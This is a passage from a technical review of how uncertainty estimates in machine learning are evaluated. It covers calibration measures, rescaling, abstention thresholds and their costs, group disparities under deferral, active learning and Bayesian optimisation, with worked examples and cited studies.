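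Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*. They trained neural networks to replace slow engineering simulations, including those of air pressure and friction on a car's surface. One of their uncertainty methods, dropout, makes 20 predictions with random parts of a network switched off and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty. The others were an ensemble of five networks and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that replaced the network's final layer.

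All the training cars were fastbacks. The researchers fitted the scale factors on another 100 fastbacks, then tested the methods on 100 new fastbacks and 100 estate cars. The "typical ratio" in the table is the square root of the mean squared ratio of error to stated uncertainty.

| Method | Spearman, fastbacks | Typical ratio, unscaled | Outcomes in 95% intervals, unscaled | Outcomes in 95% intervals, rescaled | Typical ratio on estates, rescaled |
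|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.73 | 1.25 | 90% | 95% | 1.34 |
| Dropout | 0.56 | 4.27 | 51% | 95% | 1.13 |
| Ensemble | 0.55 | 3.05 | 68% | 95% | 1.06 |

Dropout ranks the errors at different points on a car fairly well, but the errors are typically more than four times the predicted uncertainty. Rescaling corrects the intervals for new fastbacks almost perfectly. On estate cars, the rescaled intervals are too narrow again, most of all for the Gaussian process, which had needed the least correction. Dropout's pressure errors were 18% larger on estates than on fastbacks, but its predicted uncertainties were only 3% larger. A fixed multiplier can't correct that mismatch, because it changes the uncertainties for both body types by the same proportion.

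The problem was much worse for airflow around wing sections. Tangsali and colleagues rescaled the uncertainties using wing angles from the training range, then tested them on slightly steeper and shallower angles. The typical ratio rose to 4.66 for the Gaussian process and 2.05 for dropout, but their Spearman correlations were still 0.68 and 0.63. A good ranking on unfamiliar cases therefore doesn't show that the intervals still work there.

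Rescaling the uncertainty at each point also doesn't determine the uncertainty of a total. A car's drag is the sum of forces over its whole surface, so independent errors would mostly cancel. When Tangsali and colleagues computed drag separately for each ensemble member, the standard deviation of the drag was 15 to 22 times what they got by treating the points as independent. For dropout, the ratio was only about 1.1.

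#### When rescaling does change the ranking

A multiplier that varies between cases can change their order by uncertainty. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* tests this on predicted forces between atoms in lithium chloride. A single multiplier left the Spearman correlation at 0.386. Separate multipliers for four classes of atoms raised it to 0.420, and a small neural network that set a multiplier based on each atom's surroundings raised it to 0.589.

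Besides correcting sizes, the small network learns from past errors where the original score goes wrong, so it is in effect a new uncertainty score that needs its own test on new cases. In a test on catalyst surfaces, the researchers fitted the network to data without platinum, then applied it to surfaces containing platinum. The Pearson correlation there rose from 0.347 to 0.677, so the improvement carried over to at least one unfamiliar element. Unlike a single multiplier chosen by conformal prediction, the network does not guarantee that a chosen share of new errors will fall within their intervals when new cases resemble the calibration cases.

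### Measures that contradict each other

If different measures of calibration give different results, a researcher can choose a favourable one. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, compared 13 measures on 16 real and 10 artificial datasets. They also applied four recalibration methods to the real datasets. Even though they ignored changes below 3%, at least one measure improved while another got worse for nearly every combination of dataset and method.

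Some disagreement is expected because the 13 measures include accuracy and narrowness as well as calibration. The conflicts after recalibration are more worrying because recalibration is supposed to improve the uncertainties.

To find out which measures were right, Wibbeke and colleagues simulated predictions with correct standard deviations and then introduced errors into those standard deviations. When they multiplied every standard deviation by 0.9, most interval-based measures and ENCE detected the error, but the NLL usually did not. They conclude that the NLL is largely insensitive to errors in the uncertainty alone.

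Their 3% threshold is partly responsible for this result. With Gaussian errors, multiplying correct standard deviations by $k$ raises the expected NLL by

$$\ln k + \frac{1}{2k^2} - \frac12$$

At $k = 0.9$ the NLL increases by only 0.012. Whether that exceeds 3% of the NLL depends on the units of the data, so a percentage threshold makes little sense for this measure. A paired comparison with the correct uncertainties would usually detect the difference with about 1,500 cases. The NLL is still a poor way to look for modest errors in the size of the uncertainties, because the increase is so small, but at $k = 0.1$ the increase is 47.

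Wibbeke and colleagues recommend ENCE, which detected most of the faults they introduced, and advise using at least 500 to 1,000 cases with about ten bins. However, on the artificial datasets without noise, ENCE tended to rank the models in the opposite order from most other measures.

They left out Spearman correlation because Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues had judged it inferior, a judgment that probably resulted from the computing mistake discussed earlier. The omission matters because none of the 13 measures isolates how well the uncertainties rank the errors.

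### Correct size on average

Dirkson and Buehner, whose warning to weather centres came up earlier, show how an unreliable ensemble can have an average variance equal to its mean squared error. After an adjustment for ensemble size, the expected difference between the two averages is

$$-(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2 + (\sigma_x^2-\sigma_y^2) - 2(C_{xx}-C_{xy})$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x^2$ are the long-run mean and variance of a single ensemble member, and $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are those of the real weather. $C_{xx}$ is the covariance between two members, and $C_{xy}$ is the covariance between a member and the real weather. In a reliable ensemble all three terms are zero, but nonzero terms can also cancel. For example, a forecaster might widen an ensemble until its spread matches an error caused by a constant bias.

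In one of their simulations, there is no bias, the members have a variance of 4, and the real weather has a variance of 1. The covariance is 3.3 between members and 1.8 between a member and the weather. The second term is then 3 and the third is −3. The average ensemble variance is 0.70, and the mean squared error is 0.71, the same as for a reliable ensemble of 50 members with that variance.

But these forecasts exaggerate every departure from normal. If the units are degrees and the ensemble mean is 3 degrees above normal, the real temperature will be only about 1.6 degrees above normal on average. Multiplying each departure by 0.54 would reduce the mean squared error from 0.71 to about 0.02.

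The binned plot would not reveal this fault, and the correlation would be zero, because the spread in the simulation varies only by chance and is unrelated to the error. The fault appears when the analyst groups cases by the forecast itself and compares warm forecasts with cold ones. Dirkson and Buehner recommend checking the bias, the difference in variance and the difference in correlation separately.

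### Calibrated but useless for ranking

A method's uncertainties can also have the right size but no ranking value, like the constant standard deviation of 3.17 tried earlier on the five predictions. Its mean squared ratio is exactly 1, and all five 95% intervals contain their outcomes. In a large test set, a constant of the right size would also have an ENCE close to the minimum expected from sampling noise.

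The NLL penalizes a constant uncertainty, but it doesn't separate this fault from a wrong scale. Suppose errors are Gaussian and the correct standard deviations are log-normal, with a coefficient of variation of 0.5. Replacing them with the best constant raises the expected NLL by 0.22, while doubling them all raises it by 0.32. The constant therefore gets the better NLL, although the doubled uncertainties rank the errors as well as any score can and would be correct if halved. Rescaling both sets of uncertainties before comparing their NLLs would reverse the result.

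Uncertainties were close to constant in car-crash simulations by Tangsali and colleagues. After rescaling, the Gaussian process had a typical ratio of 0.99 over seven test designs, and 93% of outcomes fell within its 95% intervals. But its errors were 3.5 times as large on the two hardest designs as on the other five, while its uncertainties were no larger. Dropout's errors were 1.8 times as large on those two designs, and its uncertainties were 17% smaller. Seven designs are too few to generalize about either method, but the overall calibration figures did not reveal this failure.

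*Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* (2023) found a similar split in networks that directly output a variance. Their uncertainties were well calibrated according to ENCE but correlated poorly with error on unfamiliar data. Scores based on the density of training data around a molecule correlated relatively well.

### Which measures to report together

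For uncertainties stated as standard deviations, the most useful pair to report is the Spearman correlation with its simulated reference and the binned plot with its slope, intercept and a confidence interval for each bin. The constant uncertainty would show up in the correlation, and the evidential network's exaggerated values in the plot. Studies with too few cases for bins can report the mean squared ratio instead of the plot, but should say that uncertainties that are too large in some cases and too small in others may have cancelled out.

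Interval coverage, ENCE and miscalibration area all need to be reported with a correlation, since a constant uncertainty can do well on each. The NLL is most informative when researchers compare several uncertainty scores for the same predictions and report the NLL before and after rescaling. A large improvement means that the main problem was the size of the uncertainties, which is easy to fix. If the NLL hardly changes and the correlation is well below its reference value, the score needs better information about which cases are difficult.

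Both tests should also cover the kinds of cases the model will be used on, with any scale factor fixed beforehand. Grouping the cases by predicted value as well as by stated uncertainty would detect forecasts like those of Dirkson and Buehner. A raw distance to the training data needs only the ranking test unless it is converted into a margin of error.

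## Acting on a threshold: high correlation, poor decision

Many people use an uncertainty score to decide whether to act on a prediction or defer it, for example by asking a person, running another test or giving no answer. The right choice depends on how bad each outcome would be. Correlation doesn't account for this, so a score that correlates strongly with error can still lead to bad decisions, and one with almost no correlation can sometimes be useful.

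### When acting is worth the risk

Suppose a wrong action has a loss of 10, deferring has a loss of 1 and a correct action has no loss. If the chance of error is $p$, acting has an average loss of $10p$, which is lower than the loss from deferring when $p$ is below 0.1. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best trade-off between errors and rejected cases.

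Now take three equally large groups of cases and a model that states one fifth of the true error rate:

| Group | True error rate | Stated error rate | Average cost of acting | Cheaper choice | Choice based on the stated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 0.4% | 0.2 | act | act |
| Medium | 20% | 4% | 2 | defer | act |
| Hard | 40% | 8% | 4 | defer | act |

The stated rates rank the groups correctly, and their AUROC of 0.76 is the highest possible if nothing distinguishes the cases within a group. But all three stated rates are below 10%, so the user acts on every case, with an average loss of 2.07. The average loss would be 0.73 with the true rates, and 1.00 if the user deferred every case, which requires no model. If the stated rates had been too high, the user would at worst have deferred every case, so understating risk is the more harmful mistake here.

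A user who knows only the order of the cases can find a cutoff by trial on labelled ones. In this example, any cutoff between 0.4% and 4% lowers the cost to 0.73. But this method needs labelled cases near the cutoff, and higher error costs require more of them. Ruling out an error rate of 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 test cases with no errors among them, and ruling out 1% takes 299. The search must also be repeated whenever the costs change, which would be unnecessary with correct probabilities.

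In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) observed the same failure when the language model Qwen3-14B answered 2,000 TriviaQA quiz questions. The model rated its confidence in each answer, and a filter released the answer only if that confidence exceeded a threshold $\tau$. A correct answer earned $1-\tau$ points, a wrong one lost $\tau$, and abstaining earned 0. The table averages the results for $\tau = 0.65$ and $\tau = 0.85$. "Calibrated" means that the researchers used 500 other questions to rescale the confidence scores, without changing how the scores ranked the answers. The last filter uses a version of the model trained on 8,000 labelled answers to recognise correct ones.

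| Filter | AUROC | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.779 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| Calibrated confidence | 0.779 | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Trained filter, calibrated | 0.852 | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

Raw confidence scored worse than never answering, although it ranked the answers exactly as well as the calibrated confidence. Calibration added 0.099 points per question, and the trained filter's better ranking added only another 0.018. The gain from better ranking was about 0.029 points at $\tau = 0.65$ and 0.008 at $\tau = 0.85$. Nearly all of the additional answers came at the stricter threshold, where the calibrated confidence released two of the 2,000 answers and the trained filter released about 21%.

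Language models that call functions, for example to transfer money or delete data, need a similar filter. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) found that computing a score only from the meaningful parts of a call hardly changed the score's AUROC but improved its calibration and, by a smaller margin, its usefulness for abstaining. They also warn that developers will usually apply one threshold to all kinds of request. Average token uncertainty had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.76 on each of four kinds of request, but only 0.71 on all four combined. Total token uncertainty kept an AUROC of 0.76 on the combined set, so it is the better choice for a shared threshold, although the average did slightly better on one kind of request.

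### Safety margins

A numerical forecast may be used to set a safety margin instead of to make a yes/no choice. Suppose an electricity company holds reserve power above its forecast demand, and each missing unit costs 9 while each unused unit costs 1. The reserve that minimizes expected cost is large enough to meet demand 90% of the time. If forecast errors are Gaussian, this means holding 1.28 standard deviations above the forecast.

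Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.5 units in half of all hours and 1.5 in the other half. If the company sets its reserve using these correct values, it pays 1.76 per hour on average. If the stated values are one fifth of the true ones, their correlation with error is just as high, but the reserve falls short in 40% of hours and the average cost rises to 3.09. A fixed reserve of about 1.29 units would cost much less, 2.10 per hour, even though a constant reserve cannot correlate with error.

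### Scores that are informative only at the extremes

In the examples so far, each score ranked cases equally well across its whole range. In practice, a few extreme cases may produce most of the correlation, while the decision concerns cases in the middle.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, a wrong action costs 10 and deferring costs 1, as before. Of these cases, 100 have scores between 0.8 and 1, and 90 of their predictions are wrong. The other 900 have scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. Half of those 900 have a true error rate of 2% and half have 18%, but the score doesn't distinguish them. The Pearson correlation between score and error is 0.61, and the AUROC is 0.74. Yet acting only on scores below 0.1 costs an average of 1.00 per case, the same as deferring every case, because the threshold splits the 900 cases without regard to their error rates. A score that separated the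 2% cases from the rest would reduce the average cost to 0.64.

An analyst can detect this by plotting the error rate against the score near the threshold. If the plot is flat there, the overall correlation is irrelevant to the decision.

Even correct uncertainties tend to be less informative when they are close to average. Grimit and Mass simulated 10,000 forecasts by a perfect 50-member ensemble and used its spread to predict the distribution of errors. These predictions improved most on the overall distribution of past errors when the spread was unusually large or small. When the spread is about average, the predicted distribution is already close to the overall one.

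Some applications only need the uncertainty score to track error over part of its range. Brando, Rodríguez-Serrano and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Modelling in Deep Networks*, forecast customers' expenses for the mobile app of the bank BBVA and proposed hiding the uncertain forecasts. Low uncertainty scores mostly went with small errors. Above a score of about 100, the errors ranged from very small to very large and no longer followed the score. This does little harm if the app shows only the least uncertain forecasts, but the score would be a poor guide to which of the uncertain forecasts to check by hand.

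The share of forecasts shown also affects which model is best. The table gives the mean absolute error in monetary units among the forecasts that remain, for one million test series:

| Model and uncertainty score | Safest 25% | Safest 50% | Safest 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, variance of past spending | 12.3 | 23.5 | 56.3 | 193 |
| Recurrent network that outputs its own uncertainty | 5.0 | 15.2 | 41.1 | 218 |

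The recurrent network is less accurate overall, but on the quarter of predictions with the lowest uncertainty it has less than half the other model's error. In newer work on language models, rankings still depend on the share of predictions retained. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a score whose advantage was greatest when the model answered 50% to 60% of the questions. Near 100%, its curve crossed those of simpler scores.

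### Good ranking, but no safe cases

A score can rank cases well at every level even when none are safe enough to act on. If the error rates of the three groups were 15%, 40% and 70%, the AUROC would be 0.75, almost the same as in the original example. But every group would exceed the 10% limit, so the user should defer every case. Acting on only the safest group would raise the cost per case from 1.00 to 1.17.

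This is close to what happened when Terven and colleagues applied their trained filter to 500 questions from another dataset, NQ-Open. The filter's AUROC was 0.787, slightly higher than the AUROC of the calibrated confidence that had earned points on TriviaQA. But 43% of the answers it released were wrong, and it averaged −0.012 points. Terven and colleagues had calibrated the filter on TriviaQA, whose questions were much easier for the model.

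Recalibrating it would not have helped much. At $\tau = 0.85$ the filter released only the most confident 4.3% of answers, about 20 per training run, and 34% of those were wrong. Breaking even requires an error rate below 15% at that setting, and below 35% at $\tau = 0.65$. The loss is less certain, because automatic grading rejected some correct answers. After partial human review, the average was −0.004, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.006.

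A language model can also make the decision itself if the prompt gives the penalty for a wrong answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models 1 point for a correct answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A model should then answer only if its probability of being right is at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

In the cost example, $\lambda = 9$ because a correct action saves 1 compared with deferring and a wrong one loses 9, so the required confidence is 0.9.

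Wang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100, but the models' abstention rates hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, all ten models lost many points at penalties of 10 or more. The researchers then ignored the models' decisions and applied the formula to their stated confidence. This improved every result, but all ten models still scored below 0, the score for never answering.

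Two of the models show why good ranking is not enough. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy averaged over all levels of rejection, which increases with both correct answers and good ranking. Gemini-3-Flash had the best value, 0.533, and GPT-5-nano had only 0.178. Yet after applying the formula, Gemini-3-Flash averaged −0.169 points on a scale adjusted for the penalty, compared with −0.004 for GPT-5-nano. The average stated confidence was 0.89 for Gemini-3-Flash and 0.51 for GPT-5-nano, so the formula probably made GPT-5-nano abstain on nearly everything. An assistant that rarely answers is of little use, but abstaining was the better policy under these penalties.

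Other evidence suggests that models do use their confidence, though not fully. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B abstained more often when its confidence was low. When the prompt stated a required confidence, the model also took that into account, but an extra percentage point of confidence offset only about 0.66 points of the requirement. Models may find it easier to follow a stated confidence requirement than to work one out from a penalty. Until they do either reliably, it is safer to apply the threshold outside the model.

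### Better on average, worse for one group

The costs above are averages over everyone, and an average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose a model defers all the cases about which it is unsure:

| Group | Confident cases | Wrong among them | Unsure cases | Wrong among them | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy after deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 450 | 9 | 450 | 81 | 90% | 98% |
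| Minority | 50 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 50% | 40% |
| Together | 500 | 39 | 500 | 101 | 86% | 92% |

Deferral raises overall accuracy from 86% to 92% but lowers it in the minority from 50% to 40%. The AUROC is 0.63 overall, but 0.72 in the majority and 0.40 in the minority.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found such effects in image and text classifiers. It used five datasets chosen because models tend to rely on a misleading shortcut in them, such as predicting hair colour from gender. Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five, but on the hair-colour task, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. On MultiNLI, a language task, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap widened. Results for the worst group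 were mixed on the other three datasets.

One of those three consisted of chest X-rays. Patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, and a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does worst on patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients may not have received treatment yet, so a confident wrong answer is particularly harmful.

Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with a quantity they call the margin, which equals the model's confidence if the prediction is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. Abstaining below a confidence of $t$ removes the margins between $-t$ and $t$. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the margins, the remaining accuracy is

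$$\frac{1-F(t)}{F(-t)+1-F(t)}$$

For Gaussian margins with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, accuracy rises from 84% without abstention to 96% at $t = 1$. With mean −0.5, it falls from 31% to 18%. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad class of symmetric distributions, abstaining raises accuracy if accuracy without abstention is above 50% and lowers it if below. A usable model's overall accuracy is normally above 50%, but its accuracy in a particular group may not be.

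They also trained models to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group, which made accuracy more equal before any abstention. Abstaining then helped every group, but this training requires knowing each training case's group.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can increase existing disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. But in *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), which predicts how students will perform, a threshold that deferred 20% of all cases deferred 19–22% in each gender category. The rate rose with age, from 15–18% for the younger school years to 22–29% for the older ones. *Knowing When to Defer* does not call this unfair, because it found no group that the system deferred more often than the difficulty of its cases justified.

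Similar deferral rates don't rule out the harm that Jones and colleagues found. In the example above, the model defers half of each group, and the minority still has lower accuracy. An audit therefore needs both the deferral rate and the accuracy of the remaining predictions for every group. The choice of groups also matters. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that researchers usually check only broad categories, which can hide differences between smaller subgroups.

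### The best score depends on the user

Two people with the same forecasts may need different uncertainty scores. Grimit and Mass used their simulated 50-member ensemble to compare three simple measures of spread, which were the variance, the share of members in the most popular of ten equally likely categories, and the entropy over those categories. For each measure, they grouped past forecasts with similar values and used the errors in each group to predict the uncertainty of new forecasts.

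They considered users whose losses vary continuously with the size of the error, and users who only need the forecast to fall in the right category. The table shows the relative improvement over a prediction that ignores the current ensemble, so 0.031 means a 3.1% better score.

| Basis of the uncertainty prediction | Continuous costs | Right category needed |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.031 | 0.025 |
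| Share in the most popular category | 0.012 | 0.103 |
| Entropy | 0.017 | 0.095 |
| Full ensemble distribution | 0.060 | 0.164 |

Variance is the best of the three simple measures for the first kind of user and the worst for the second, probably because it does not depend on where the category boundaries lie. If a road crew needs to know whether the temperature will fall below freezing, a forecast centred on 0 degrees has a 50% chance of being on the wrong side, however small its spread. A forecast of 8 degrees with a larger spread may be much safer. A study that compares the measures by their correlation with absolute error would favour variance, even though it is the least useful of the three to this crew.

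The full distribution was best for both kinds of user, so both should use it rather than a simple measure if it is reliable. But this simulation assumes a perfect ensemble, and real ensembles often need correction first. The two category measures also produce many ties when the ensemble is small.

### A useful score with almost no correlation

The chemistry study by Rasmussen and colleagues contains the reverse case. When they trained their logP network on 10,000 molecules instead of 150,000, the distance score from its last layer had a Spearman correlation of −0.04 with error, compared with a simulated reference of 0.07.

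The molecules with the very highest uncertainties had clearly larger errors, even though the score looks useless when judged by correlation. In the lower half of the binned plot, the relationship between uncertainty and error looked random or even slightly reversed. Four more networks trained on other sets of 10,000 molecules gave similar results, so a single unlucky training set doesn't explain the pattern.

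A rank correlation gives little weight to such a small group. Suppose the 5% of cases with the highest scores have errors twice as large as usual, and the score is uninformative for everything else. With Gaussian errors, the expected Spearman correlation is only about 0.06, and a slight reversal among the other 95% would reduce it to zero. A chemist who can repeat 5% of the calculations would still benefit from choosing those with the highest scores, but should not use low scores to pick reliable molecules. The cutoff also needs a test on new molecules, because it is easy to find an informative region by searching for one afterwards.

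### Evaluation when the costs are unknown

If the loss from each outcome is known, the most direct evaluation is to apply the decision rule to test cases and add up the losses. This total should always be compared with the totals from acting on every case and from deferring every case, because a complicated method can do worse than either.

Researchers who publish a method usually don't know the costs, since a hospital and a film recommender may later use the same score. Instead, they often choose a coverage, the share of cases accepted, and report the selective risk, the error rate among those cases. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), for example, reports it at coverages of 80% and 90%. Such figures are easy to understand but useful only to someone who wants that coverage. In the original three-group example, the error rate is 2% at a coverage of one third, 11% at two thirds and 21% at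 full coverage. A report on 80% coverage would miss one third, the only level that beats deferring everything.

Some scores also can't reach the coverage a user wants. A score with three values allows only three non-zero levels of coverage, unless the user breaks ties at random. Sun et al. (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, therefore treat resolution and ranking quality as separate conditions for using a score in practice.

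Fixing coverage helps when comparing a filter with a model trained to abstain, which typically has a single coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the filter to match that coverage and compares the error rates, which avoids having to decide what an abstention is worth. The comparison shows which method is better at that coverage, but not whether the coverage is sensible.

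Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, accept fixed thresholds for particular applications but argue that developing methods requires a measure that covers all thresholds. They propose one based on generalised risk, which counts the accepted errors as a share of all cases, including the deferred ones. This quantity is directly related to cost:

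$$\text{cost per case} = 10 \times \text{generalised risk} + 1 \times (1-\text{coverage})$$

In the three-group example, acting only on the easy group gives a generalised risk of 0.67%, so the cost is $0.067 + 0.667 = 0.73$, as before. Averaging generalised risk over all coverages gives their measure, AUGRC. For right/wrong labels and an accuracy of $a$, it equals

$$(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

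Unlike AUROC, this measure improves when the model makes fewer errors. Its value in the example is 0.061, which means that, averaged over all coverages, 6.1% of cases are errors that the user accepts.

The more common measure averages selective risk instead, and a few confident errors can dominate that average. On one image dataset, Traub and colleagues found that it gave a better score to a method with lower accuracy and worse ranking. Several of the confident errors that caused this were on ambiguous or mislabelled images. Switching to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

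Traub and colleagues are right that a single threshold is too narrow a basis for developing methods. But AUGRC gives every coverage equal weight, including levels no user would choose, which is also an assumption about users. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over a limited range of coverages if some are clearly irrelevant.

Another solution is to publish the cost for a range of possible deferral costs. The next table does this for the three groups, keeping the cost of an error at 10:

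| Cost of deferring | Best result without a score | Using the true error rates | Using the stated rates, one fifth of the true ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 2.07 | 1.73 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 2.07 | 2.07 | 2.07 |

Acting on the true rates saves money when deferring is neither very cheap nor very expensive. Acting on the stated rates saves nothing at any of these five costs, although they rank the groups equally well. Readers can find the row closest to their own situation, so the researchers don't have to guess it. If the researchers also published the score and outcome of every test case, users could apply their own costs and check the groups that matter to them.

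## Searching and optimising: when the decision seeks out hidden errors

A threshold sorts cases that arrive on their own, but in many uses the model's output also determines which cases come up. A chemist screens thousands of candidates and makes the ones with the best predictions, or a training program adjusts a language model until its answers score highly. A correlation computed on ordinary test cases may then be weak evidence of how well uncertainty tracks error on the cases the search ends up with.

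### How a search concentrates rare mistakes

Suppose a model predicts the value of 10,000 candidates. For 9,950 of them, the predictions follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the stated uncertainties have a Spearman correlation of 0.50 with the errors. The model badly overrates the other 50 and gives them low uncertainties. Their predictions are centred on 5, with the same standard deviation. Even if these 50 have the lowest uncertainties and the largest errors, the correlation over all 10,000 candidates only falls to 0.48.

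Now suppose the chemist makes every candidate with a prediction above 4. On average, about 42 overrated candidates and 0.3 ordinary ones qualify. Nearly every choice is a mistake, and the uncertainties don't help the chemist spot it. Subtracting the uncertainty from each prediction, a common precaution, makes the problem worse because the overrated candidates have the smallest uncertainties.

The risk grows with the size of the search:

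| Candidates searched | Chance that the one with the best prediction is overrated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

A small pilot would therefore usually go well, because a random test set of 200 cases would contain one overrated candidate on average, too few to affect any of the usual measures.

### Active learning: paying for noise

In active learning, developers choose which cases to label next, often those with the highest uncertainty. The value of a label depends on how much it improves the model, which is not the same as how wrong the current prediction is. Suppose half of the possible experiments have measurement noise with a standard deviation of 3 and nothing left to learn. The other half have no noise, but the model's lack of knowledge causes errors with a standard deviation of 1. An uncertainty score of 3 for the first half and 1 for the second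 is exactly right, and with Gaussian errors its correlation with absolute error is 0.51, the highest possible for this mix. Yet choosing the cases with the highest scores would put every label in the noisy half, and the model would not improve.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, may have run into this problem. A reward model is trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers. Gleave and Irving used each method to choose 4,096 training examples from about 93,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries. For each choice, they drew 16 comparisons at random and took the one with the highest score under that method. Neither the model's total uncertainty nor the disagreement within an ensemble gave significantly better accuracy than random choice. They suspect that total uncertainty favoured pairs on which human judgments are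 close to random.

To find out why disagreement also failed, they treated the probabilities from a model trained on all the data as the truth, so they knew the noise exactly. Disagreement then had a Spearman correlation of at most 0.36 with the remaining model error. The ensemble members all started from one pretrained language model, which probably made them too similar. The correlation test revealed the weakness of disagreement here only because the error no longer included the noise.

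Results since then are mixed. In *Object-Flow Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on automated laboratories, choosing experiments by predictive uncertainty beat random choice for both models tested, averaged over 16 simulated functions. It also beat a rule that only spreads the experiments out, so the benefit didn't come from variety alone. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested choosing preference data for language models by disagreement among automatic judges, but three training runs were too few to show a benefit or rule one out.

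#### Uncertainty scores for simulated atoms

Neural networks can replace slow quantum calculations of the forces between atoms, but if a simulation reaches an arrangement of atoms unlike the network's training data, the network may predict the wrong forces and the simulation may become unstable. In *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials*, Tan, Urata and colleagues compared four uncertainty scores for such networks: the disagreement within an ensemble, the variance predicted by a single network, the uncertainty from an evidential network, and a mixture model's measure of how much a structure differs from the training data.

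They used Spearman correlation because active learning should find the structures with the largest errors. But they considered the improvement after active learning, relative to random sampling, a better measure.

For ammonia, each network began with 78 low-energy structures. An optimiser then distorted known structures to raise the estimated uncertainty, while favouring structures likely to occur in a simulation. The researchers calculated the true forces for the new structures and retrained the networks. Two rounds added 40 structures per method. The share of simulations that remained stable rose from 33% to 85% for the mixture model, and by about 30 to 40 percentage points for the other three methods. However, only the ensemble then accurately predicted the energy barrier for turning the molecule inside out, so the best method depended on the purpose of the simulation.

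For silica glass, all four scores ranked the test errors relatively well, but they led to very different simulations. After one round of new data, the ensemble's simulations stayed stable for much longer than before, while the evidential network's did not improve. Tan and colleagues conclude that the ensemble found more useful structures in a way their evaluation measures did not capture. Part of its advantage is that averaging several networks also makes the forces more accurate. A second round made the ensemble's simulations less stable, even though its test errors fell. The study compares the scores with one another but not with random sampling, so it doesn't show how much adding 40 randomly chosen structures would have helped.

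### Bayesian optimisation: prediction and uncertainty together

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best value of something expensive to measure, such as the yield of a chemical reaction. A cheap model called a surrogate gives a prediction $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every untested option, and a formula combines them to choose the next measurement. A common choice is expected improvement over the best result so far, $f^+$:

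$$\text{EI} = (\mu-f^+)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu-f^+}{\sigma}$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of a standard Gaussian. Suppose the best result so far is 10. Option A has a prediction of 10.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and option B has a prediction of 9 and a standard deviation of 2. Their expected improvements are 0.20 and 0.40, so the program measures B. Dividing both standard deviations by four doesn't change any correlation with error, but the expected improvements become 0.20 and 0.004, so the program measures A instead.

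The size of the uncertainties therefore matters, but Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023) found in *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization* that making them more accurate rarely helped. They ran 1,000 searches with each of four surrogates on standard test functions. Each search began with ten random points, and they used the surrogate to choose 90 more. Regret is the gap between the true optimum and the best point found, so lower is better.

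| Surrogate | Regret | Regret with recalibration | Correlation of calibration error with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.0013 | 0.0012 | 0.02 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.0022 | 0.0038 | 0.07 |
| Random forest | 0.032 | 0.040 | −0.04 |
| Random search | 0.301 | – | – |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.561 | 0.586 | −0.23 |

Over all the surrogates, higher calibration error went with higher regret (a correlation of 0.28), but within each type of surrogate the relationship disappeared or reversed. This is another case of the pooling problem, because the Bayesian neural network was both badly calibrated and bad at searching, and it produced most of the overall correlation. It also did worse than random search, which no calibration measure would have shown.

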